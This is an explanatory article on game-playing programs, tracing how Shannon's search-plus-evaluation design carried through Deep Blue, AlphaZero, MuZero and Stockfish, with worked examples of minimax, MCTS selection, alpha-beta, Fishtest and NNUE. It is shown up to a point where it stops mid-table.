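# Why Game-Playing AI Kept Explicit Search After Learning to Evaluate Positions

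## Search, evaluation and the parts of a game-playing program

Most strong programs for games such as chess, Go, poker and Stratego combine search, which looks ahead through possible continuations, with evaluation, which estimates how well a player stands in a given position. Programmers originally wrote both by hand. Since the 1990s, and especially since about 2016, neural networks trained on large numbers of games have taken over most of the evaluation. Search has changed much less. In the leading programs for chess, Go and poker, the search procedure is still handwritten and still runs before nearly every move.

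Shannon (1950) described this design in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* before there were computers that could run it. Alan Turing worked on a similar program in the same years. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on games and machine learning, the computer Turing tried in 1952 could not execute his program, so he followed its instructions by hand at a chessboard, taking about half an hour per move.

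### The game tree

Chess is a game of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position and know every earlier move, and it has no element of chance. Shannon points out that in every position, therefore, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. A program could in principle find out which by building the game tree. The tree starts at the current position, called the root, and branches for every legal move and reply until each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Working backwards from those endings gives the true result of the root.

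The game tree is far too large to search completely. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Shannon calculated that a machine examining one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A dictionary with the right move for every position is also impractical. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so there are far fewer positions than lines, but Plaat still puts their number at about 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go.

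A few games have an exact formula for evaluating positions. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, one can write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is losing; otherwise that player is winning. Shannon notes that a program with such a formula needs to search only one move ahead. It applies the formula to each position it could move to and picks the best. Engineers had already built a machine that played perfect Nim this way.

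### Evaluation and minimax

Nobody has such a formula for chess, so Shannon proposed an approximate one. It adds up points for each side, and the score of the position is White's total minus Black's. A pawn is worth 1 point, a bishop or a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king is worth 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. Each pawn with a structural weakness (doubled, backward or isolated) subtracts half a point from its side's total, and each legal move available to a side adds a tenth. Shannon took the piece values from ordinary chess teaching, but the half point and the tenth were his rough guesses.

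With an approximate score available, a program can cut the tree off at some depth, score the positions there and work back. Where White is to move it takes the highest score, and where Black is to move it takes the lowest, on the assumption that each side plays its best. This is minimax. Suppose White has three moves to consider, Black has three replies to each, and the scores are in pawns:

| White's move | Score right after the move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest of the three |
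|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a defended pawn | +1.0 | −8.0, +0.9, +1.1 | −8.0 |
| Rook goes to an open file | +0.4 | +0.2, +0.3, +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Knight retreats | −0.3 | −0.5, −0.4, −0.2 | −0.5 |

A program that scores only the positions right after its own move takes the pawn, since +1.0 is the highest number in the second column. Black then recaptures, and White has won a pawn but lost a queen, for a net score of 1 − 9 = −8. Minimax takes Black's replies into account by using the last column, where the highest number is +0.2. It therefore selects the rook move, and +0.2 becomes the value of the root. In general, White picks the move i whose lowest score across Black's replies j is highest.

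The formula counted the material correctly in that example, since White was a pawn up after the capture until Black replied. Shannon makes the same point with an exchange of queens, in which one side is briefly a queen ahead, and concludes that a formula of this type applies only to fairly quiet positions. Extra terms for captures in progress might help, but Shannon thinks it better to follow out the particular moves. Plaat likewise explains that chess programs need search because a static evaluation misses what captures and other tactics are about to change.

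Search deals with the next few moves. Shannon wanted the evaluation to cover advantages likely to outlast the lines the program calculates, such as a sound pawn formation or control of the centre. Always stopping at the same depth causes problems because the program will sometimes stop halfway through an exchange. Shannon therefore proposed testing whether the position is stable. If a piece is under threat at the cut-off point, the program searches further along that line until the position settles, up to a limit of perhaps ten moves.

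### Four parts, each hand-written or learned

Examining every move takes too long. Three moves by each side give about 10⁹ positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at an optimistic one microsecond per position, and Shannon still expected the program to play weakly. Human experts examine far fewer positions. Shannon cites an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered 16 variations and 44 positions. Shannon therefore proposed a further function, h(P, M), to decide whether move M in position P deserves examination. Checks and captures would get high values and quiet moves low ones, and the value required would rise with depth in the tree. Such a filter can discard moves that only look bad, such as a winning sacrifice.

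Shannon's outline of the program keeps these jobs in separate routines, and the same division fits programs written seventy years later:

- The rules, or simulator: code that lists the legal moves and produces the position after each one.
- The evaluation, which scores a position.
- The choice of moves to examine, which is the job of h.
- The search procedure: the master routine that calls the others, decides how the tree grows and turns the scores into a move.

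People can write any of these parts by hand, and a program can in principle learn any of them from data. Shannon expected to write them all, but he also considered a self-improving program, in which a higher-level routine would adjust the terms and coefficients of the evaluation based on the results of games. The known methods for this did not seem very practical to him in 1950. Even so, he chose the evaluation as the part to be learned and would have left the search procedure unchanged.

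In learned programs, the value of a position is an estimate of how well a player will do from there, usually on a scale where a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If a player can expect to win 50% of the time, draw 30% and lose 20%, the value is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. A policy is a rule or network that gives each legal move a probability. It can play by itself by always making its most probable move, or it can direct a search, as Shannon's h does. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program with one network trained to output both a value and a policy. AlphaZero uses these outputs to guide Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a form of look-ahead that grows its tree one simulated line at a time.

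AlphaZero learned from self-play, or games against itself, but the idea is much older. Gerald Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program, TD-Gammon, started with random weights and chose the moves that its network rated highest. After each move, it adjusted the network to shrink the gap between its previous estimate and its new one. According to Plaat, this training brought TD-Gammon to the level of an intermediate human player, and it reached world class once Tesauro added a simple search.

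Backgammon involves chance, but both players can see the whole position. In games with hidden information, players can't see everything that matters, such as an opponent's cards in poker or the ranks of enemy pieces in Stratego. A program for such a game has no single known position to put at the root of its search tree. It also has to be unpredictable, because if a poker player bets only on strong hands, opponents soon learn to fold. Good play therefore requires choosing moves at random with well-chosen probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

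### Measuring strength

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the formula predicts

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, released version 19 in September 2026 and measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. For d = 44 the power of ten is about 0.776, and 1/1.776 is about 0.56, so the new version should score about 56 points in 100 games against the old one. A gap of 200 points corresponds to 76 points in 100 games, and a gap of 400 to 91.

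The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone on a list would change none of its predictions, so a rating has meaning only within the group of players and the conditions of play that produced it. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3553, 3627 and 3665 for short, long and very long thinking times. Its lead over the previous version on those lists is 29, 0 and 19 points. Comparisons between games are even less reliable. A version of the Go program AlphaGo once reached 4858, but that is not evidence that it plays Go better than Stockfish plays chess. Silver and colleagues also note that the many draws in top-level chess bring ratings closer together, so equal gaps in chess and Go need not reflect equal progress.

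### From Deep Blue to the present

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, came close to Shannon's plan. It had lost to him 4–2 the year before, and an upgrade between the matches doubled its speed to 200 million positions per second. In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, credit its success to a single-chip chess search engine, the use of 480 such chips in parallel, a complex evaluation function, and a strong emphasis on search extensions, which are rules for following some lines deeper than others. Grandmasters supplied the opening moves, and a database covered endings with few pieces.

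Deep Blue combined unusually fast search with an evaluation that was partly hand-written and partly learned. People chose the features, and the team used a database of master games to help set the weights of the evaluation's adjustable parts, of which there were about 8,000. People usually remember Deep Blue as a triumph of brute force, but Plaat remarks that one could fairly call the result a victory for machine learning as well.

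Speed also mattered less than the choice of which moves to search. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz played the world champion Vladimir Kramnik on an ordinary processor, searching 8 million positions per second. That was a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate, but Deep Fritz still searched 17 to 18 half-moves deep on average in the middle game because it had good rules for which lines to extend.

The table compares Deep Blue with three later programs. Pluribus, from 2019, beat leading professionals at six-player poker. Its blueprint strategy is a rough plan for the whole game, computed in advance, and subgame solving works out a finer strategy for the current situation during play. Alpha-beta search is minimax that skips branches that cannot affect the choice. NNUE is a type of small evaluation network that needs little recalculation after each move.

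| Part | Deep Blue (1997) | AlphaZero (2017) | Stockfish 19 (2026) | Pluribus (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or simulator | Hand-written, partly in hardware | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written |
| Evaluation | Hand-chosen features, weights partly fitted to master games | Learned from self-play | Learned (NNUE) | Computed through self-play (blueprint) |
| Choice of moves to examine | Hand-written | Learned policy inside a hand-written formula | Mostly hand-written | Hand-written limit on bet sizes |
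| Search procedure | Hand-written alpha-beta | Hand-written MCTS | Hand-written alpha-beta | Hand-written subgame solving |

The second row changes most from left to right. Stockfish made the whole change between August 2020, when it added a network evaluation, and 2024, when version 16.1 removed the hand-made evaluation entirely. The bottom row contains several different algorithms, and people wrote all of them.

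All four programs use explicit search, which is a written procedure, outside any network, that generates possible continuations, evaluates them and uses the results to choose a move. This definition leaves open whether a trained network might do something similar within its layers. Explicit search around a network is also a kind of scaffold, the code and fixed procedure around a trained model that control when it runs, what input it receives and how its output is used. The term is more often used for software agents built on language models, where the scaffold might run the model in a loop and pass its requests to other programs.

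Shannon wanted programs to search more than a human would, because computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising what matters in a position. Trained networks have removed much of that weakness, and Nim shows that a good enough evaluation leaves hardly any need for search. The problem is to explain why the strongest chess and poker programs still rely on search, and why their search procedures are still mostly hand-written when their evaluation is learned.

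## AlphaZero: a learned network guiding Monte Carlo tree search

DeepMind developed AlphaZero in 2017 from its Go program AlphaGo. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves, and it beat a leading program in each game. It ran its hand-written search before every move, in both training games and matches.

The search is a version of MCTS, which Go programmers had used since 2006. Nobody had found a good evaluation formula for Go, so those programs judged a position by rollouts, playing it out to the end many times with fast, partly random moves and counting the wins. The method is named after the Monte Carlo casino because of these random games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that such programs reached a strong amateur level with the help of hand-made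 patterns for choosing moves. The paper introduced AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, which evaluates positions with a trained network instead of rollouts. AlphaZero uses nearly the same search.

### One simulation

For each legal move from a position in the tree, the program stores four numbers:

- P, the prior: the probability that the network gave the move.
- N, the number of simulations that have passed through the move.
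- W, the sum of the values that those simulations returned.
- Q = W/N, the average of those values.

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games. A simulation consists of selection, expansion and backup.

Selection starts at the root. At each position, the program follows the move with the highest score under this rule:

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here "total visits" is the sum of N over the moves from that position, and c is a constant. Q is higher for moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move is visited more. The bonus also grows slowly while other moves are being visited, so the search eventually returns to a neglected move.

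Suppose c is 1.5 and the root has three legal moves with 15 visits between them. The square root of 15 is about 3.87.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 3.87 / 11 = 0.32 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 3.87 / 5 = 0.35 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 3.87 / 2 = 0.29 | 0.29 |

The program selects B. The network preferred A, but B has returned better values so far, and its bonus is slightly larger too.

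The program then applies the same rule to the opponent's replies to B, and so on down the tree, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. In the expansion step, it adds this position and runs the network on it once. The network's move probabilities become the priors of the new moves, which start with N = 0 and Q = 0. The network also outputs a value v between −1 and +1, which estimates the game's result. If the game has ended at this position, the program uses the actual result instead.

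In the backup, the program returns along the path it took, and for every move it adds 1 to N, adds v to W and recalculates Q. It reverses the sign of v at alternate levels, since a good position for one player is bad for the other. Suppose the new position is worth −0.30 to the player at the root. Move B now has 5 visits and an average of (4 × 0.20 − 0.30)/5 = 0.10. With 16 total visits, the scores become 0.43 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C, so the program starts the next simulation with A.

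When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value, Q, because a high average may rest on only two or three evaluations. It then reuses the part of the tree below the chosen move in the next search.

In practice c can vary. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), the paper on AlphaZero's successor MuZero, gives a formula in which c rises slowly with the number of visits to a position. It starts at 1.25 and reaches about 1.29 after 800 visits and about 5.2 after a million, so very long searches spread over more moves than they would with a fixed c.

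Q is an average, whereas alpha-beta search takes the best score for each side in turn. In the first AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network better. If Black has four equally good replies, all truly worth 0 to White, and the network scores them +0.1, −0.3, +0.2 and 0.0, the average is 0, which is correct. Alpha-beta search passes the lowest score, −0.3, up the tree, although it has the largest error of the four.

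That argument is plausible, but the paper has no experiment that runs the same network under both kinds of search. Averaging is also slow to register a reply by Black that refutes White's move, because the reply lowers the average only slightly until the search has visited it many times. The selection rule does direct more and more visits to such a reply, and with unlimited simulations the averages converge on the minimax value. Stockfish's later success with a network inside alpha-beta search also suggests that network errors are not a major obstacle to minimax.

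### How search trains the network

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so its first priors and values are worthless. The program plays games against itself anyway, searching before every move. For each position it stores π, the share of the root visits that each move received, and z, the final result for the player to move (+1, 0 or −1). Training then adjusts the network's weights θ so that its move probabilities p and its value v reduce this loss:

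loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The squared difference measures the error in the predicted result. The sum over the legal moves a is smallest when the network gives each move the same probability as the search did. The term with the small constant k penalises large weights, which limits overfitting.

Suppose the search in the earlier example continues to 800 visits, and A, B and C receive 200, 560 and 40 of them. Then π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, while the network gave 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The policy part of the loss is 1.09 and would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched π exactly. Training therefore raises the probability of B. If the player to move went on to win and the network's value for the position was 0.15, the value part of the loss is (1 − 0.15)² = 0.72, and training raises that value estimate too.

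The updated network guides the search in later games, and the cycle repeats. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in the blog post *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as becoming its own teacher. More exactly, the network learns from the searches it guides. After 800 simulations, the program has evaluated hundreds of positions further down the tree, so the search probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the network's own. The network learns to approximate those probabilities in a single evaluation, so the next search starts from better priors and spends its visits on better lines.

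Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) call this policy iteration, which alternates between estimating how well the current policy does and using those estimates to improve it. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues use search for both steps. The visit shares supply the improved policy and the results of games played with search supply the estimates, so search shapes both of the network's outputs.

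After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0, running on four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) while its opponent used 48. The new training method was not the only cause of that result, because the network's design had also changed. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more.

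A comparison with a network trained on human games better isolates the effect of the training method. The team gave this network the same design as AlphaGo Zero's and trained it on games from an online Go server. It predicted professionals' moves more often than AlphaGo Zero's network, 54.3% of the time against 49.0%. But AlphaGo Zero, whose network was trained to copy its own search, beat the player with the human-trained network within its first 24 hours of training.

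Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the visit shares amount to mathematically. They show that the shares track the policy y that maximises

Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c√n / (m + n)

where n is the total number of visits, m is the number of legal moves and KL is a standard measure of how far y departs from the network's policy P. The best y puts high probability on moves with high values but stays near the network's policy, and λ sets how strongly the network holds it back. With three legal moves and c = 1.5, λ is 0.32 after 15 visits and 0.05 after 800. A short search therefore returns something close to the network's own policy, while a long one mostly follows the values it has found. DeepMind's engineers had designed the selection rule by hand, independently of this theory.

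The theory also explains why the improvement can fail when simulations are few. Visit shares are ratios of whole numbers, so a short search can express them only coarsely. If the values stayed fixed during the search, the largest gap between the visit shares and the ideal policy would be at most (m − 1)/(m + n), where m is the number of legal moves and n the number of simulations. For a chess position with 30 legal moves, that limit is 0.035 after 800 simulations but about 0.7 after 10. A move without any visits gets no new estimate, and *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* reports that AlphaZero can fail to improve its network for this reason. That paper instead samples the root moves without repetition. Grill and colleagues calculate the ideal policy directly from the search values and use it in place of the visit shares. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior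 Policies* (2026) continues work on that replacement.

Training also needs variety. If AlphaZero always played its most-visited move, many of its games would be nearly identical. In training it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits. It also mixes noise into the priors at the root, three parts network to one part noise, so that a move the network wrongly rates low still has a chance of being searched. But random choices weaken the games. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) tries to reduce this loss of strength with a search that stops refining the opponent's replies after a few visits, which leads to more unusual positions. In tests with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of AlphaZero's type, games suitable for training were up to 70 Elo points stronger.

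### What DeepMind removed and what it kept

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 already combined neural networks with MCTS. It first learned from games by human experts, and it had separate policy and value networks, took hand-made features as input and used rollouts alongside its value network. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the hand-made features and the rollouts, and merged the two networks into one.

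AlphaZero used a more general method than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected each Go position to get eight training examples from it. Chess has no such symmetry, so AlphaZero didn't use this technique in any of its three games. AlphaGo Zero had also used a new network to generate games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game trial against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and kept updating a single network. For chess, it had none of the hand-made evaluation terms, opening moves, endgame tables or rules for extending and cutting lines that Stockfish used at the time.

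Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of each game that AlphaZero still used. It had the complete rules, which it used to generate positions in the search tree and to score finished games. The network's inputs and outputs were arranged to match the layout of the board. The amount of exploration noise depended on the typical number of legal moves. Training games that ran too long were stopped, and in chess and shogi they counted as draws.

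That list covers only knowledge of particular games, so it omits the search procedure, which people also designed. They chose the selection rule, the averaging of values and the use of visit counts to pick a move, and training changed none of these. An automatic optimiser tuned the numerical settings of AlphaGo Zero's search, but not its form. The trained network could not replace the search, since by DeepMind's own ratings AlphaGo Zero's network alone was about 2,100 Elo points weaker than the full program.

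In 2019, MuZero replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained three connected functions. The first turns the board into a hidden state, a set of numbers with no prescribed meaning. The second predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward from a hidden state and a possible move. The third outputs a policy and a value for a hidden state. The search uses the second function to predict the result of each move, and it receives the list of legal moves only at the root. The hidden state doesn't need to contain enough information to reconstruct the board, as long as the policies, values and rewards predicted from it are accurate. With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record on a collection of 57 Atari games, with 50 simulations per search. On one of them,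 Ms. Pac-Man, the team replaced search-based training with Q-learning, a standard method that needs no search, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The program learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score, which supports the idea that search provides a better training signal.

| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
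| Human games in training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hand-made input features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rollouts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rules inside the search tree | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Learned model |
| Search procedure | Hand-written MCTS | Hand-written MCTS | Hand-written MCTS | Hand-written MCTS |

### The matches against Stockfish

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, or about 4.8 million and 4.2 billion in the one minute allowed per move. Silver and colleagues attribute the result to the network, which directs the search towards the most promising lines, and compare this to the more selective, human-like search that Shannon proposed.

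Chess programmers and players objected to the match conditions. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, published a statement by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Stockfish has code for spending extra time on critical moves, and Romstad pointed out that a fixed minute per move made this useless. The Stockfish version was a year old and ran on 64 threads (parallel streams of computation), far more than anyone had properly tested. DeepMind had allowed one gigabyte for its hash table, the memory in which an engine stores positions it has already searched, which was too small for that many threads. Romstad expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions, but he did not claim that Stockfish would have won.

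The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura also complained about the hardware, telling Doggers that AlphaZero was basically using a Google supercomputer and Stockfish something like his own laptop. The comparison was unfair to the match, in which AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, but closer to the truth about training, for which DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, a figure that Romstad called highly misleading. The same amount of computation would take more than two years on one TPU.

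DeepMind replied with a larger match, reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Stockfish now had the processor settings from its win in the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship and could manage its own time. It also had a 32-gigabyte hash table and a database of solved endgames, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018).

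| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Elo difference implied by the score | about 100 | about 52 |
| Time allowed | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's threads and hash table | 64 threads, 1 GB | 44 threads, 32 GB |
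| Positions per second, AlphaZero and Stockfish | 80 thousand, 70 million | 60 thousand, 60 million |

AlphaZero clearly won again, so the 2017 settings did not explain its earlier victory, though they may well have exaggerated the margin. The Elo difference implied by the score fell by about half, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted. But longer thinking times tend to produce more draws anyway, so the change does not show exactly how much the old settings had hurt Stockfish.

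In other matches in the 2018 paper, AlphaZero beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 by a similar margin, and it won when games began from standard human openings or from those of the 2016 championship. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. AlphaZero came closest to showing a weakness when Stockfish had a strong opening book. Pete reports that Stockfish then won a substantial number of games with White, though not enough to win the match. Silver and colleagues had added some randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves to avoid duplicate games, and they say that this led to more losses.

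Better settings for Stockfish could not make the hardware equal, because Stockfish was built for ordinary processors and could not use TPUs, while AlphaZero would have been very slow without them. Silver and colleagues compare one of the TPUs to a high-end graphics card, the Titan V, but add that the designs are not directly comparable. ChessBase, a chess software and news company, pointed out that a $1,200 consumer card performed almost as well as the Titan V, so AlphaZero's match hardware was expensive but far from a supercomputer.

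The two programs also differed in both evaluation and search, since Stockfish 8 combined a hand-made evaluation with alpha-beta. Silver and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's success calls into question the belief that alpha-beta is inherently better for chess. That is fair, but the matches could not establish that MCTS is better, because the network might have accounted for the whole advantage. Separating the effects of evaluation and search would require giving an alpha-beta program a learned evaluation, which Stockfish's developers did in 2020. By then, Leela Chess Zero was already playing Stockfish in public tournaments.

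## Stockfish and Leela: how chess engines changed evaluation and kept search

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network that could replace the program's hand-written evaluation, but they kept the alpha-beta search. When they played the two versions against each other, the one with the network was about 90 Elo points stronger. Because both versions used the same search program, this tested evaluation directly, which the AlphaZero matches could not do. The network was tiny compared with AlphaZero's because alpha-beta search has to score millions of positions per second.

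### Alpha-beta search

Alpha-beta search gives the same answer as minimax but skips positions that cannot affect it. In the earlier example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Suppose the program examines the rook move first. Black's replies score +0.2, +0.3 and +0.5, so White can count on +0.2. Next is the queen's capture of the pawn, where Black's first reply scores −8.0. Black will play that reply or a better one, so the capture is worth at most −8.0 to White. The other two replies cannot make it better than the rook move, so the program skips them, which chess programmers call a cut-off. Black's first reply to the knight retreat scores −0.5, which is also below +0.2, so the program skips the other two replies there as well. It has scored five positions instead of nine and still chooses the rook move, with a value of +0.2.

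In a deeper tree, the program keeps track of two numbers along each line. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. Once the program knows that a position's value is outside the range between alpha and beta, it stops examining that position.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had started with the knight retreat, then tried the rook move, then the capture, and had always looked at Black's weakest reply first, it would have scored all nine positions.

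With perfect ordering the saving is enormous. Suppose every position has 35 legal moves and the program looks 8 half-moves ahead. Minimax has to score 35⁸ positions at the ends of the lines, or about 2.25 trillion. To prove that the root is worth at least some value v, the program needs only one good move at each of White's turns, though it has to check every reply by Black. The tree then branches at only four of its eight levels, which gives 35⁴ positions, or about 1.5 million. To prove that the root is worth no more than v, it needs every move by White but only one good reply by Black, which gives another 35⁴. The two sets have one position in common, so the total is

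2 × 35⁴ − 1 = 3,001,249

The same reasoning gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 for the small example. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta can search eight half-moves ahead with about twice the work minimax needs to search four.

No program can order its moves perfectly, because it would have to know the best ones already. Stockfish gets closer through iterative deepening, which the Chess Programming Wiki lists among its search methods. The program searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, and uses the results of each search to order the moves in the next.

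### Pruning rules and Fishtest

Besides cut-offs, which never change the result of a search, Stockfish uses many rules that can change it, because they let it look much further ahead in the lines that probably matter.

Some of these rules reduce search depth. Moves late in the order are usually bad, so the program searches them less deeply and searches a move again at full depth only if it scores unexpectedly well. Other rules discard moves entirely. Near the end of a line, futility pruning skips quiet moves if the evaluation is so far below the score needed that a quiet move is unlikely to make up the difference. In null-move pruning, the program lets the side to move pass. If that side's position is still too good for the opponent to have allowed it, the program assumes that a real move would do at least as well and stops searching the position. This assumption fails in the rare positions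 where every legal move is worse than passing.

Quiescence search, which developed from Shannon's test for stable positions, extends some lines beyond the depth limit. There the program examines only captures and a few other forcing moves, and at each step the player to move may accept the current evaluation instead of capturing.

These rules contain many constants, such as the margin in futility pruning or the number of half-moves by which to reduce a late move. The project chooses both rules and constants by playing games on Fishtest, a testing system that runs on volunteers' computers. According to Stockfish's guide for contributors, *Creating my first test*, the changed program first plays the current one in games of 10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move. If it passes, it plays again at 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. Maintainers then review the code and may still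 reject a change that adds a lot of complexity for a small gain.

Both tests are sequential, so they have no fixed number of games. Fishtest compares two hypotheses about the size of the gain and stops when the results favour one of them strongly enough, at odds of about 19 to 1. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the hypotheses as 0 and 2 points for the short games and 0.5 and 2.5 for the long ones. The points are in normalised Elo, a variant of the Elo scale on which a test's expected length does not depend on how often games are drawn. The test is easier for changes that simplify the code, with hypotheses of −1.75 and +0.25. One simplification in the guide, which removed a multiplier from the scaling of the evaluation, needed 38,008 short games and 91,232 long ones to pass.

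Noise would hide effects this small if one side often got the better opening. Fishtest therefore plays every opening twice with colours reversed and treats the pair as one result with five possible values, from two losses to two wins. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, this requires substantially less testing than counting wins, draws and losses game by game.

Fishtest can also tune constants automatically. Suppose a pruning margin is 100. Fishtest plays a version with 110 against a version with 90, moves the margin slightly towards the winner's value, and repeats this thousands of times with smaller and smaller steps. It can adjust many constants at once.

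By the release of Stockfish 16 in 2023, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores. According to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the network of Stockfish's rival Leela, Fishtest tests over 10,000 potential improvements a year. Calling Stockfish's search hand-written is therefore only partly accurate. People devise the rules and write the code, but match results determine which rules are kept, and an optimiser sets many of the numbers.

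Speed matters as much as cleverness in this process. According to the contributors' guide, a patch that makes the program 1% faster has an estimated 85% chance of passing the normal tests. A neural network that slowed the search would need to evaluate positions much more accurately to be worth including.

### NNUE: an evaluation built for fast search

The solution came from computer shogi. Yu Nasu described it in *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018), a document for the 2018 World Computer Shogi Championship, where the first program to use it was about to compete. Nasu explains that most of the strongest shogi programs used a linear evaluation, which scored a position by adding up learned weights, one for each arrangement of three pieces in it. After a move, the program only had to add and subtract the weights that involved the moved piece. But a plain sum gives an arrangement the same weight in every position,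 even if it is valuable in one and useless in another.

Neural networks can express this, and Go programs had succeeded with large ones. Those networks needed graphics cards, which are efficient when they evaluate many positions in one batch. Alpha-beta search is hard to batch because the score of one position often determines whether the program needs to look at the next. Nasu designed a network that evaluates one position at a time on an ordinary processor with little delay. It is called NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network".

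Each input combines the square of a player's own king with the type, owner and square of one other piece. It is 1 if that combination is on the board and 0 if not. In chess, there are 64 king squares, 10 kinds of other piece (five types in two colours) and 64 squares for that piece, giving 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs. At most 30 inputs are 1 in any position, because the board holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings. A piece on a given square has separate weights for each king square, so the network can learn, for instance, that a black knight on f4 matters more when White's king is on g1 than when it is on b1.

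The first layer produces 256 numbers. Every input has its own column of 256 weights, and the output of the layer is the sum of the columns whose inputs are 1, plus a constant column. With all the pieces on the board, that means adding about 30 columns. The program stores this sum, however, and most moves barely change it. If a pawn goes from e2 to e4, one input turns off and another turns on:

new sum = old sum − column for the pawn on e2 + column for the pawn on e4

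So a quiet move takes two column updates instead of about 30. For example, with columns of three numbers instead of 256, suppose the stored sum is (12, −5, 30), the e2 column is (3, 1, −2) and the e4 column is (4, −1, 6). Subtracting the e2 column and adding the e4 column gives (13, −7, 38), exactly what the program would get by adding up all the columns again. A capture takes three updates, because the program also subtracts the captured piece's column. A king move takes more work because every input for that player includes the king's square, so the program has to rebuild the sum.

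The program keeps two such sums, one built around each player's king, and applies every update to both. To evaluate a position, it puts the sum for the player to move first and passes the resulting 512 numbers through three small layers. Nasu's shogi network had these dimensions:

| Layer | Inputs | Outputs | Weights | Work after a quiet move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, for each king | 125,388 | 256 | 32,099,328, shared by both players | Two columns |
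| Second | 512 | 32 | 16,384 | All of it |
| Third | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | All of it |
| Output | 32 | 1 | 32 | All of it |

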